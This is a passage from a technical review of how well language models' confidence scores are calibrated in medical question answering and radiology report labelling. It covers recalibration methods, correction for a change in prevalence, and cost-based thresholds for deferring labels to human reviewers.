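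Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of every figure. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Shin, Park and colleagues studied a task closer to report labelling in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026). Three models answered simulated patient questions about 200 real radiology reports and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded all 12,000 answers. Its grades matched those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of the 1,200 answers the panel checked.

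The models' confidence ratings were mostly near the top of the scale. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 9 for 71%, and Grok at 10 for 69%. When GPT-4o mini gave a rating of 8 or higher, its answer was inadequate 16.1% of the time, the same as its overall rate. Across the three models, the correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124.

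Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88%) had a rating of 8 or higher, but so did nearly all the good answers, so a high rating from any of the models was little reason to trust an answer. A low rating from Claude was a reason to check the answer, because only about 3% of its answers were rated below 8, and these included 10 of its 26 serious errors.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become less confident when information is missing. The study first added warnings to 500 exam questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% without a warning to 90% with the strongest one. GPT-5's average confidence stayed at about 80%, slightly below its accuracy, and its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.07.

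The warnings didn't remove anything from the questions, and the models' accuracy hardly changed, so good calibration didn't require lower confidence. The researchers, however, interpret the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

Their second test is stronger evidence of a problem. They replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as correct. GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time, with an average confidence of 69% and an ECE of 0.60. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, with an average confidence of 86%. The new option was a little misleading, since the question still contained enough information to determine the answer. That may explain why the models avoided it, but it doesn't justify their confidence in the wrong answers they chose.

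Results with truly incomplete information are more encouraging. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, had two models diagnose patients from between 1% and 100% of the case information. As the models received more information, their accuracy and stated confidence both rose. With the simplest prompt for confidence, the correlation between accuracy and confidence over six levels of information was 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama-3.1 and 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. These high correlations don't show that the stated confidence was accurate, because a model that was 30 points too confident at every level would have a perfect correlation.

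Models that read images have similar problems. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays, although it was right about only 55% of the patients. Newer models can also be underconfident. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, which covers diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.25, and its Brier score was so low that the model must have been mostly underconfident.

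### When token probabilities do better

Token probabilities are sometimes quite well calibrated without any correction. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared them with stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The adaptive calibration error of GPT-4o's token probabilities was below 10 points. Smaller or older models did much worse, with errors of 20 to 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, more than 30 for GPT-3.5 and more than 40 for Phi-3-Mini.

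Every model in that study had a better Brier score with token probabilities than with stated confidence. For GPT-4o the difference was tiny, 0.09 compared with 0.10, and some of the larger models had a lower calibration error with stated confidence. A hospital that uses a strong hosted model might therefore lose little if the service returns only text, without token probabilities.

In weaker models, stated confidence and token probability can differ greatly. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answers, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probability for the chosen answer averaged only 28%, compared with 25% for an even split across the four options. The model was right 16% of the time, so its token probability was much closer to its accuracy. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8% and its token probability averaged 66%, but it was right 24%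 of the time.

Token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.33 in Sharma and colleagues' study. Qwen's ECE of 0.085 on the PET/CT reports is the best for a prompted model on radiology text among these studies, and Gemma's was more than twice as high on the same reports. Token probabilities therefore have to be tested for each model and task.

### What causes the errors?

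Researchers have proposed many explanations, but have tested few of them on medical text and almost none on report labelling.

**Preference training.** After instruction tuning, developers usually train a chat model further on comparisons between answers, to make it produce the kind people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this could make the model overconfident. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy on exam questions closely before this further training, and less closely afterwards. This shows the effect only for token probabilities in one model that is now old.

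The explanation for poorly calibrated stated confidence on medical text is still conjecture. Boie and colleagues suggest that differences in training may affect how models use the scale from 0 to 100, but they didn't test this. Preference training alone can't explain the miscalibration, because OpenAI uses it for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, yet GPT-5 was much better calibrated on the same exam questions. Settling the question for report labelling would require testing the same model on the same reports before and after preference training.

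**Favoured numbers.** Models clearly give a few numbers more often than others, as the 9s and 10s on patients' questions show. The usual explanation is that they copy how people write, since people write "90% sure" far more often than "83% sure". This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Rounding alone would do little harm, since rounding an accurate probability to the nearest 10% would change it by at most five points. The larger problem is that models write the same high number for easy and hard cases. This may partly reflect the probabilities that the models compute, rather than just a habit in how they write numbers. On the PET/CT reports, the token probabilities were also close to 0% or 100%, which matched the high ratings. For Llama-3-8B on exam questions with no correct answer, however, the stated number was high even though the token probabilities were almost evenly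 split.

**Certainty after the first token.** A model often splits a long word into several tokens, and the first may make the rest almost certain. Ren and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which takes five tokens. The model gave the first, "Ant", a very low probability, but gave the others such high probabilities that the average was 75%.

Averaging token probabilities can make an answer look more certain than it is. Suppose the first of five tokens has a probability of 10% and the other four have 92% each. The average is about 76%, but the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of all five, is only 7%. Nobody has shown how much of the overconfidence in published results comes from averaging. The effect should be small in report labelling if the program reads the probability at the token where the labels first differ, as with "present"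 and "absent". It would be large if a developer averaged over a whole JSON answer, because the brackets and the names of findings are nearly certain whatever the label is.

There is a sound argument that writing out reasoning before the answer pushes the label's token probability towards 100%, but none of these studies measured this effect on report labels. Qwen gave extreme probabilities on the PET/CT reports even with its reasoning mode turned off, so reasoning isn't necessary to produce them.

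Reasoning doesn't seem to make stated confidence much more reliable. Shin and colleagues had their models explain each answer first, and the confidence ratings were still poor, but they didn't test the same models without an explanation. Ren and colleagues compared prompts with and without reasoning for two models on three datasets. Reasoning improved the correlation between confidence and accuracy in one case, made little or no difference in three, and clearly lowered it in two. The largest drop was from 0.90 to 0.60, for Llama-3.1 on real conversations between doctors and patients. Each correlation comes from only six points, so the safest reading is that reasoning gave no consistent benefit.

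**Ambiguity in the report.** RadAnnotate's high ECE for uncertain findings suggests that hedged wording is partly responsible for poor calibration, but the model for those findings also had the fewest training examples. Scarcity alone doesn't explain that model's poor accuracy, because the model for absent findings also had few examples (552 sentences) and was the most accurate of the four. Hedges lack the regular pattern of denials such as "no effusion". Shetty and colleagues didn't publish an ECE for absent findings, so their results can't separate the effects of ambiguity and scarcity on calibration.

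Ambiguity doesn't have to cause miscalibration. Suppose that 70% of radiologists would label "likely atelectasis" as present and 30% would label it as uncertain. No labeller could match a randomly chosen radiologist more than 70% of the time, but it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave "present" a 70% chance. A model that gives 95%, as it might for a plain statement, is overconfident. Researchers could test for this by having several radiologists label the same hedged sentences and comparing the model's probabilities with the split in the radiologists' labels. If each sentence has only a single agreed label, researchers can't tell whether the model misread the report or was too sure about a sentence on which experts disagree.

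## Can the probabilities be corrected?

A hospital can correct a labeller's probabilities if they are wrong in a consistent way, using a simple formula and a set of expert labels, without retraining the model. Such a formula cannot separate right labels from wrong ones that were given the same probability. Separating them requires a different way of producing the probabilities. A correction that works at one hospital can also fail at another where the finding is rarer.

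### Rescaling the probabilities

To recalibrate a labeller, developers run it on reports that experts have labelled (the calibration set), fit a function that maps its probabilities to the observed frequencies, and apply that function to new reports. They should leave out any reports the model trained on, because it does better on those than on new ones. Including them would push the corrected probabilities too close to 0% and 100%, as scikit-learn's software guide *Probability calibration* explains.

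Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It divides every logit by the same number, *T*, before applying softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

The arithmetic is the same as for the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, but here developers fit *T* to the calibration set. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, "present" had a probability of 83%. With *T* = 2, the four probabilities become 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%. "Present" is still the most likely label, but with much less confidence. A *T* below 1 would raise its probability above 83%.

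Developers can use temperature scaling even when a service returns probabilities without logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling gives the same result as dividing the logits by *T*. Developers can therefore also apply the method to probabilities that a model writes in its answer, although a stated 100% stays at 100% at any temperature.

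Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Fitting one number doesn't take much data, but a very small calibration set can make the probabilities worse. If the labeller makes no mistakes on it, the best *T* is zero, which turns every probability into 0% or 100%. A labeller that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 reports. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting *T* go below 1. That prevents the problem, but then *T* can't correct underconfidence, which was probably the main error in the stated probabilities for spinal MRI reports.

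Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate modern neural networks and tested it mostly on photographs. The method reduced one image model's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. On a set of news articles, the improvement was smaller, from 0.080 to 0.041.

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. For a finding that is either present or not, it computes:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

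Here *z* is the log-odds of the original probability, log(*p̂* ÷ (1 − *p̂*)). The number *a* works like 1/*T*, and *b* moves every probability up or down.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original probability rises, choosing the steps that minimise the squared difference from the expert labels. If reports given 90% turn out to be positive less often than reports given 80%, it merges the two groups into one step. Because it doesn't assume any formula, it needs more data, and the scikit-learn documentation recommends it over Platt scaling only above roughly 1,000 cases.

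The invented pneumothorax labeller that gave 1,000 reports a probability of 2%, 65% or 95% shows how much the choice can matter. The table gives the best fit of each method to those reports:

| Original probability | Observed frequency | Temperature (*T* ≈ 1.2) | Platt (*a* ≈ 0.57, *b* ≈ −1.69) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 65% | 20% | 63% | 21% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% | 92% | 50% | 50% |

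Temperature scaling hardly helps, because it can only move probabilities towards 50% or away from it, and this labeller's probabilities are too high on only one side of 50%. The ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.059 because scaling makes the probabilities wrong for the 900 reports where they were right. Platt scaling works well because *b* can lower all the probabilities together. Isotonic regression matches perfectly, but only because the table shows its results on the same reports it was fitted to.

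### Rescaling cannot tell right labels from wrong ones

For a finding that is either present or absent, temperature scaling and Platt scaling don't change how reports rank by their probability of being positive. Isotonic regression also keeps the order, except that it can create ties. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can slightly change which reports have the highest confidence. But if two reports start with identical probabilities, all three methods keep them identical.

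If a labeller writes "95%" next to every label and is right 84% of the time, recalibration would change every 95% to 84%. The probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but still useless for deciding which labels to check. GPT-4o mini's ratings of its answers to patients came close to this case.

Shetty and colleagues tested isotonic regression on RadAnnotate, their system for marking up chest X-ray reports. They corrected each third of the data using a fit to the other two thirds (three-fold cross-validation). For observations that were definitely present, the ECE fell from 0.068 to 0.034. For uncertain ones it fell from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still a large error. Uncertain observations were rare in the test set, so there was little data to fit the correction to.

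They also measured the effect on automation. RadAnnotate accepts a sentence without review if its confidence scores are above certain cut-offs. With the most permissive cut-offs, recalibration reduced the number of accepted sentences by 20% and raised their match score from 0.865 to 0.890. (The match score is the number of phrases that exactly match the experts' annotations, divided by that number plus the extra and missed phrases.)

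Most of that gain probably came from accepting fewer sentences. Before recalibration, the system accepted 229 of 255 test sentences at the permissive cut-offs and 161 at stricter ones, where the match score was 0.895. A 20% cut leaves about 183 sentences, and a cut-off between the two would have given a match score of roughly 0.890 without recalibration. Recalibration made the scores easier to interpret, but there is no sign that it made them much more useful for finding errors. For uncertain observations, no cut-off reached even the lowest target score, before or after recalibration.

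### Producing the probability another way

Sharma and colleagues estimate probabilities by comparing the real case with invented ones, instead of asking a language model for a diagnosis and using its confidence. The model writes invented case descriptions for each possible diagnosis, and a program converts these and the real case into embeddings and measures how close they are. The program starts with many guesses spread across the diagnoses, drops those whose descriptions are too far from the real case, and repeats this with a stricter limit each time. The probability of a diagnosis is its share of the surviving guesses.

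On the seven-diagnosis case reports, this method had an average accuracy of 96% across six models and an ECE of 0.032. Its probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.76.

The elaborate procedure may not be responsible for most of the improvement, though. Sharma and colleagues also built a simple classifier that compared each case's embedding with a typical one for each diagnosis, and fitted a temperature to 20% of the cases. With one of the six models, the simple classifier had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.017 for the full method, and was slightly better at detecting errors. Unlike the simple classifier, the full method doesn't need labelled cases, but it takes 15 to 25 seconds per case.

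Neither approach clearly suits report labelling. Case reports about different diseases differ throughout, but "no pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" differ by one word and may have very similar embeddings. Sharma and colleagues tested diagnoses, not findings that a report might describe as absent.

Another option is to combine the answers to several prompts. Ben-Atya, Gavrielov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent-Based Uncertainty Awareness Improves Automated Radiology Report Labeling* for Hebrew reports on scans of patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. A small Llama model answered six versions of the same yes-or-no question, such as whether the report indicated a narrowing of the small intestine, and explained each answer. A larger Llama model then read the six answers and chose "definitely yes", "likely yes", "uncertain", "likely no" or "definitely no".

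The average F1 over 23 findings rose from 0.27 for a single prompt to 0.40. It reached 0.48 when the researchers kept only the "definite" answers, which excluded a third of the cases. The labels were still poor despite these large relative gains. Even among the "definite" answers, average precision was 0.40, so a typical positive label was more likely to be wrong than right. The small Llama model doesn't officially support Hebrew, which may explain much of this.

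The larger model added little, because simply averaging the six answers gave an F1 of 0.39. A small BERT model that the group had trained on the same kind of reports did much better. Its average agreement with the radiologist's labels (Cohen's kappa) over the 23 findings was 0.63, compared with 0.30 for the prompt ensemble, although the two figures come from partly different reports.

Ben-Atya and colleagues describe the larger model's uncertainty as the best calibrated, but they didn't compute an ECE. Their evidence is that its typical uncertainty score was 0 for right answers and about 0.5 for wrong ones. This is evidence that the score discriminates between right and wrong answers, but it doesn't show how often a "likely yes" is right.

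### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* with a reward-based method called ConRad. Their model writes reports from chest X-ray images, so the results are only indirect evidence about labellers that read text, but the same kind of reward could work for both.

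After writing a report, the model gives its confidence from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a number *p* between 0 and 1. For confidence in a single sentence, the reward is proportional to:

*f* log(*p*) + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *f* is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is the cross-entropy from temperature scaling with the sign reversed.

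The logarithmic reward is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that stating the true chance of being right gives the highest average reward. If that chance is *q*, the average reward for stating *p* is *q* log(*p*) + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being correct, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 70%, −0.69 for stating 50%, and −0.93 for stating 95%. Stating 95% does worse than stating 70% because the larger penalty when the sentence is wrong outweighs the smaller penalty when it is right.

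Many reasonable-looking rewards don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap between *p* and the outcome. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty would be 0.42 if the model output 70%, but only 0.30 if it output 100%. A model trained on this penalty would learn to output 100% whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

During training, the program samples several answers for the same images, compares their rewards, and makes the better ones more likely. It updates the model only on the tokens that express confidence, so that the reports stay about the same. For whole reports, the program replaces *f* with a quality score between 0 and 1, which another language model assigns by comparing the report with the radiologist's.

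Before training, the model's confidence in whole reports had an ECE of 0.642. Ordinary fine-tuning on reports with their quality scores written at the end reduced this to 0.206, and ConRad reduced it to 0.106. A hidden-state classifier did nearly as well as ConRad, at 0.121. On a second dataset that the model hadn't trained on, ConRad's ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 without the training.

Calibration improved less for confidence in individual sentences, where the ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239, and these confidence scores still did not separate correct sentences from wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.63).

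A reward of this kind calibrates a model's confidence only to whatever the reward measures. If the language model that grades the reports penalises missed findings too little, the trained model will be too confident in reports that miss findings. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore had three clinicians rate 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and their ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.27 but remained weak. For report labelling, the reward could come directly from expert labels, which would avoid the problem but cost more.

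### When the finding is rarer

Every correction so far assumes that new reports resemble the calibration set. Suppose a labeller is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 20% of reports describe a pleural effusion, and it gives one report an 80% chance of describing one. If the same report came from a hospital where 5% of reports describe an effusion, the right probability would be about 46%.

The reason is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a report equal the odds beforehand times the strength of the evidence in the text.

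1. At the first hospital, the odds before reading are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
2. After reading, they are 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, so the text made the finding 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 times as likely in terms of odds.
3. At the second hospital, the odds before reading are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053.
4. The same text raises them to 16 × 0.053 = 0.84, which is a probability of 0.84 ÷ 1.84 = 46%.

Moving between these two hospitals always multiplies the odds by 0.21:

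| Probability at 20% prevalence | Correct probability at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

A plain statement such as "small left pleural effusion" is such strong evidence of the finding that prevalence hardly affects the probability. The correction matters most for ambiguous reports, where a hospital also most needs an accurate probability.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the formula for any number of labels. It multiplies each label's probability by the label's new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

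The calculation assumes that only the share of reports with an effusion changes. Reports with an effusion must read the same at both hospitals, and so must reports without one. This could easily be false, and the formula can't correct for it. For example, if the second hospital has fewer effusions because its patients are less ill, the effusions it does have may be smaller and its radiologists may hedge more about them.

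Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in prevalence either. The correction multiplies the odds by 0.21, which subtracts 1.56 from every log-odds, but temperature scaling can only divide the log-odds by a constant. Platt scaling can subtract the 1.56 by adjusting *b*.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, confirmed this on 30 medical tasks with models that classify images rather than reports. They calibrated the models on data where every category was about equally common, then tested them on increasingly uneven mixes, up to ten to one. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, even with temperature scaling. When Godau and colleagues added a term like *b* and weighted the calibration data to match the new prevalence, the error stayed close to zero. This required an estimate of the new prevalence but no new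 labels.

If nobody knows the new prevalence, it can be estimated from the labeller's output. Saerens and colleagues start with the old prevalence, correct the probabilities, take their average as the new prevalence, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a classifier trained on data split evenly between the two classes. When the true prevalence was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true prevalence would have raised accuracy to 94.0%.

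*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) points out that the estimation method assumes calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks don't usually produce. Recalibrating first, with a term like *b*, made the method more accurate than two newer ones. A hospital would therefore have to recalibrate the labeller on the original data before correcting it for the new prevalence.

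### How many local labels does a rare finding need?

Estimating prevalence takes a moderate number of expert labels. If experts label 1,000 random reports and find that 50 describe an effusion, the true prevalence is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The corrected probability in the example above would then be between about 38% and 52%, which is imprecise but much better than the uncorrected 80%.

Checking that the corrected probabilities are right takes more, and the number that matters is how many positive reports the sample contains. I­n medical statistics, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 positive cases, and ideally 200 or more, for testing a model on new patients. They studied models that predict patients' outcomes, so the figures are only a rough guide for labellers.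 The table applies them to random samples of reports, and assumes two minutes per report, the middle of the one to three minutes that Shetty and colleagues give for detailed annotation:

| Prevalence | Reports for 100 positives | Reports for 200 positives | Expert time for 100 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 67 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 333 hours |

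Marking a single finding as present or absent is probably faster than that, but even at 30 seconds per report, labelling the reports for a finding with 1% prevalence would take over 80 hours.

Calibration curves from smaller samples can be misleading. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 positive cases. Chance alone made the curves vary widely around the correct line.

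Hospitals can save work by having experts read a larger share of the reports that the labeller flags than of those it doesn't. The invented pneumothorax labeller flags about 300 of every 3,000 reports, and about 96 of those are positive. If experts read all 300 and a random 600 of the other 2,700, they would find about 108 positives in 900 reports. They would have to read roughly 2,000 reports chosen at random to find as many. Each of the 600 must count 4.5 times in the analysis, so that together they represent all 2,700 unflagged reports. The estimated miss rate would depend heavily on chance, because the 600 would contain only about 12 missed cases.

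## How does a system choose which reports a person should read?

Most systems choose by probability. They accept a label when its probability is close enough to 0% or 100%, and pass the other reports to a person. A hospital can set the cut-offs by weighing the harm of a miss or a false alarm against the effort of a review, but the cut-offs only work if the probabilities are accurate. No cut-off can separate an error from a correct label with the same probability.

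### Thresholds and coverage

For a finding that is either present or absent, the program needs two thresholds. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a version in which the program answers "absent" when its score is below the lower threshold, answers "present" when it is above the upper one, and defers to a person when it is in between. Coverage is the share of labels that the program accepts without a person. Moving the thresholds apart lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among the accepted labels.

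An accuracy-rejection curve shows this trade-off. Researchers sort the labels by confidence, defer the least confident first, and plot the accuracy of the remaining labels against the share deferred. With two possible labels, confidence usually means the distance of the probability from 50%. The invented pneumothorax labeller, which gave 1,000 reports a probability of 2%, 65% or 95%, produces this curve:

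| Reports deferred | Labels left | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 914 | 91.4% |
| The 60 at 65% | 940 | 902 | 96.0% |
| Also the 40 at 95% | 900 | 882 | 98.0% |
| Also half of the 900 at 2% | 450 | about 441 | 98.0% |

Sending the first 100 reports to a person removes 68 errors. Sending more helps little, because the 18 remaining errors have the same probability as the 882 remaining correct labels.

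The area under the curve summarises the system's performance in one number. If the program chose reports for human review at random, the area would equal the labeller's accuracy across all reports. A high area can therefore come from accurate labels, from confidence scores that tend to be higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, or from both.

### Setting the thresholds from costs

Suppose that a missed pneumothorax costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 2, in whatever unit the hospital likes. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the probability that the finding is present, the average cost of each option is:

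- accepting "absent": *p* × 100
- accepting "present": (1 − *p*) × 10
- review: 2

Let *p* be the probability that the finding is present. The system should accept "absent" when *p* is below 0.02 and "present" when *p* is above 0.80, because in those ranges accepting the label has a lower expected loss than a review. Between those values, a person should read the report.

In general, the lower threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a false alarm. As the cost of a review rises, the thresholds move closer together. In this example they meet when a review costs about 9, and above that deferral is never worthwhile.

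Ranking by distance from 50% ignores these costs. It is the best rule if the probabilities are right and every error costs the same, but it does badly when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

| Probability | Cheaper label | Average cost of accepting it | Cheapest choice | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Absent | 1.0 | Accept | 49 points |
| 3% | Absent | 3.0 | Review | 47 points |
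| 9% | Absent | 9.0 | Review | 41 points |
| 50% | Either side of the midpoint: present | 5.0 | Review | 0 points |
| 85% | Present | 1.5 | Accept | 35 points |
| 99% | Present | 0.1 | Accept | 49 points |

A program that ranked reports by how close their probabilities are to 50% would send a person the report at 85% before the one at 3%, although only the one at 3% is worth reviewing. It would also start with the reports at 50%, but a review is most useful at about 9%.

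A single distance from 50% does not work as the cut-off for both "absent" and "present". If the program accepts "absent" only when the estimated probability of a finding is below 2%, the same distance means accepting "present" only above 98%. People would then read every report between 80% and 98%, which would be a greater burden than the false alarms they prevented.

### When the probabilities are wrong

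The cost rule accepts the 40 reports that the invented labeller scored at 95%. At that score, two of them should be false alarms, but 20 are. The false alarms cost 200, whereas reviewing all 40 reports would have cost 80.

The 65% probability for the 60 reports is just as badly calibrated, since only 20% of them describe a pneumothorax. That error doesn't change the decision, because 20% and 65% both fall between the thresholds and the program defers the reports either way. Miscalibration changes the decision only when it moves a probability across a threshold.

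Near the lower threshold, a small calibration error can double the cost of accepting reports. The 900 reports given a 2% probability of pneumothorax would cost the hospital 1,800 whether it accepted or reviewed them. If 4% of them actually described a pneumothorax, accepting them would cost 3,600, but the labeller's expected calibration error (ECE) would rise by only 0.018.

Underconfidence wastes reviewers' time instead. In *OmniMed-Jev*, a study of models that read images, Tang and Chen (2026) point out that it sends people cases that a program could have handled. The tuned spinal MRI model from Strong and colleagues is probably an example, because it seems to have given most absent findings a 25% or 30% chance of being present. With the costs above, the program would defer nearly all of these labels to reviewers, although almost all of them were right. Recalibration could correct this.

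*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single confidence threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a report labeller, this could mean fitting a threshold for each finding, which requires enough expert-labelled examples of the rare ones.

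### Giving the reviewer reasons

Strong and colleagues call their method "guided deferral". The program takes a label's probability, *p*, and computes 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, which runs from 0 at even odds to 1 at certainty. It defers any label that scores below a threshold to a person. With a threshold of 0.6, it would defer every label with a probability between 20% and 80%.

The reviewer then receives the model's written answer, which includes its reasons for and against and its probability. In the compressed nerve example, the reason in favor is that the report describes narrowing where the nerve leaves the spine, and the reason against is that the report never names the condition. The reviewer can check both reasons in the report. In a small pilot study, this guidance improved people's decisions.

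The program can use one probability to decide which labels to defer to a person and another to choose the label. When it deferred fewer than 5% of the labels, Strong and colleagues got the best results by using the hidden-state classifier's probability to decide what to defer and the average of that probability and the model's stated one to choose the label. They found only weak evidence (p < 0.1) that this was better than using the classifier's probability for both. At higher deferral rates the two strategies did not differ significantly, and both did better than all the others.

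Averaging the two probabilities may help because their correlation was only 0.53, so one could sometimes correct the other. But the guidance includes the stated probability, which didn't cause the deferral. A reviewer could see "90%" on a case that the program deferred because the classifier gave it 50%.

The areas under the accuracy-rejection curve look impressive:

| Labeller | Source of the probability | Area |
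|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | Stated | 0.897 |
| Always answers "absent" | None | about 0.95 |
| 70B, untuned | Stated | 0.974 |
| 13B, tuned | Stated | 0.988 |
| 13B, untuned | Hidden-state classifier | 0.995 |
| 13B, tuned | Average of the two | 0.997 |
| 13B, tuned | Hidden-state classifier | 0.997 |

About 95% of the labels were negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would score about 0.95. The untuned small model's stated probabilities scored lower.

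The tuned model's area of 0.988 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.98 that random deferral would have given, since about 98% of its labels were right. The hidden-state classifier's labels were about 99% right, and its ranking raised the area to 0.997, closing most of the gap between 0.99 and a perfect 1. With so few positive labels, these differences depend on a handful of errors. The area also averages over every deferral rate, including ones no hospital would use.

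The share of reports that a person has to check can be much higher than the share of labels the program defers. Each spinal report has 18 labels. If the program deferred 5% of labels independently, 60% of reports would have at least one for a person to check. Uncertain labels probably cluster in the same reports, so the real share would be lower, but still well above 5%.

### Automating part of the work

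RadAnnotate uses a separate confidence threshold for each type of phrase. Shetty and colleagues chose the thresholds on one half of their test data and tested them on the other. In their best strict setting, the threshold was 0.74 for anatomy, 0.91 for findings that were definitely present and 0.95 for absent findings. The program accepted an item only if at least 95% of its phrases met their thresholds.

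The system accepted 140 of the 255 items and sent the other 115 to review. The accepted items had a match score of 0.919, compared with 0.772 for those sent to review, so the confidence scores helped to find the harder items. About one phrase in 12 in the accepted items was still wrong, extra or missing.

Shetty and colleagues call these 255 items "reports", but they must be sentences. The test set had only 100 reports, which the researchers split into 511 sentences, and 255 is about half of those. This undermines their estimate that review time falls from 510 minutes to 230, a saving of 55%. They allow two minutes per item, which is the middle of their range for a whole report, but 255 sentences come from only about 50 reports.

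The study also projects that the system could process 55% of a 10,000-report archive without review. That doesn't follow from its results, which are for individual sentences. If each sentence had an independent 55% chance of acceptance, only about 5% of five-sentence reports would need no review. The true figure is probably higher than 5%, because difficult sentences tend to occur together, but the study didn't measure it.

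The paper also seems inconsistent about uncertain findings. According to the text, no threshold made them reliable enough, so every item with an uncertain finding goes to review. But the results table lists their threshold as 0.00, which would accept them all.

The counts suggest, though only indirectly, that the program followed the text. In the most permissive setting, the other thresholds should have stopped only 1% or 2% of sentences, but 26 of 255 (10%) went to review, which is close to the share of test sentences that contained an uncertain finding. It matters whether the program followed the text because about half of the phrases that the model marked as uncertain were wrong.

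The thresholds apply only to phrases the models found. If a model overlooks a finding, there is no confidence score to check against the threshold, and the program may accept the sentence. The model for definite findings missed about 23% of them. The match score counts these omissions, but they don't cause the program to send a sentence to a reviewer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each report a set of possible labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. The common "split" version works like this:

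1. Run the labeller on reports that experts have labelled, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
2. Choose an error rate, such as 10%, and find the score that about 90% of these reports do not exceed, with a small correction for the sample size.
3. For a new report, keep every label whose score is no higher than that cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so that the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A report with 83% for "present" and 11% for "absent" gets a set containing only "present". A report with 50% for "present" and 40% for "uncertain" gets a set containing both. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a single label as a confident answer, several labels as uncertainty, and an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify. A hospital could accept the single labels and have a person read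 the other reports.

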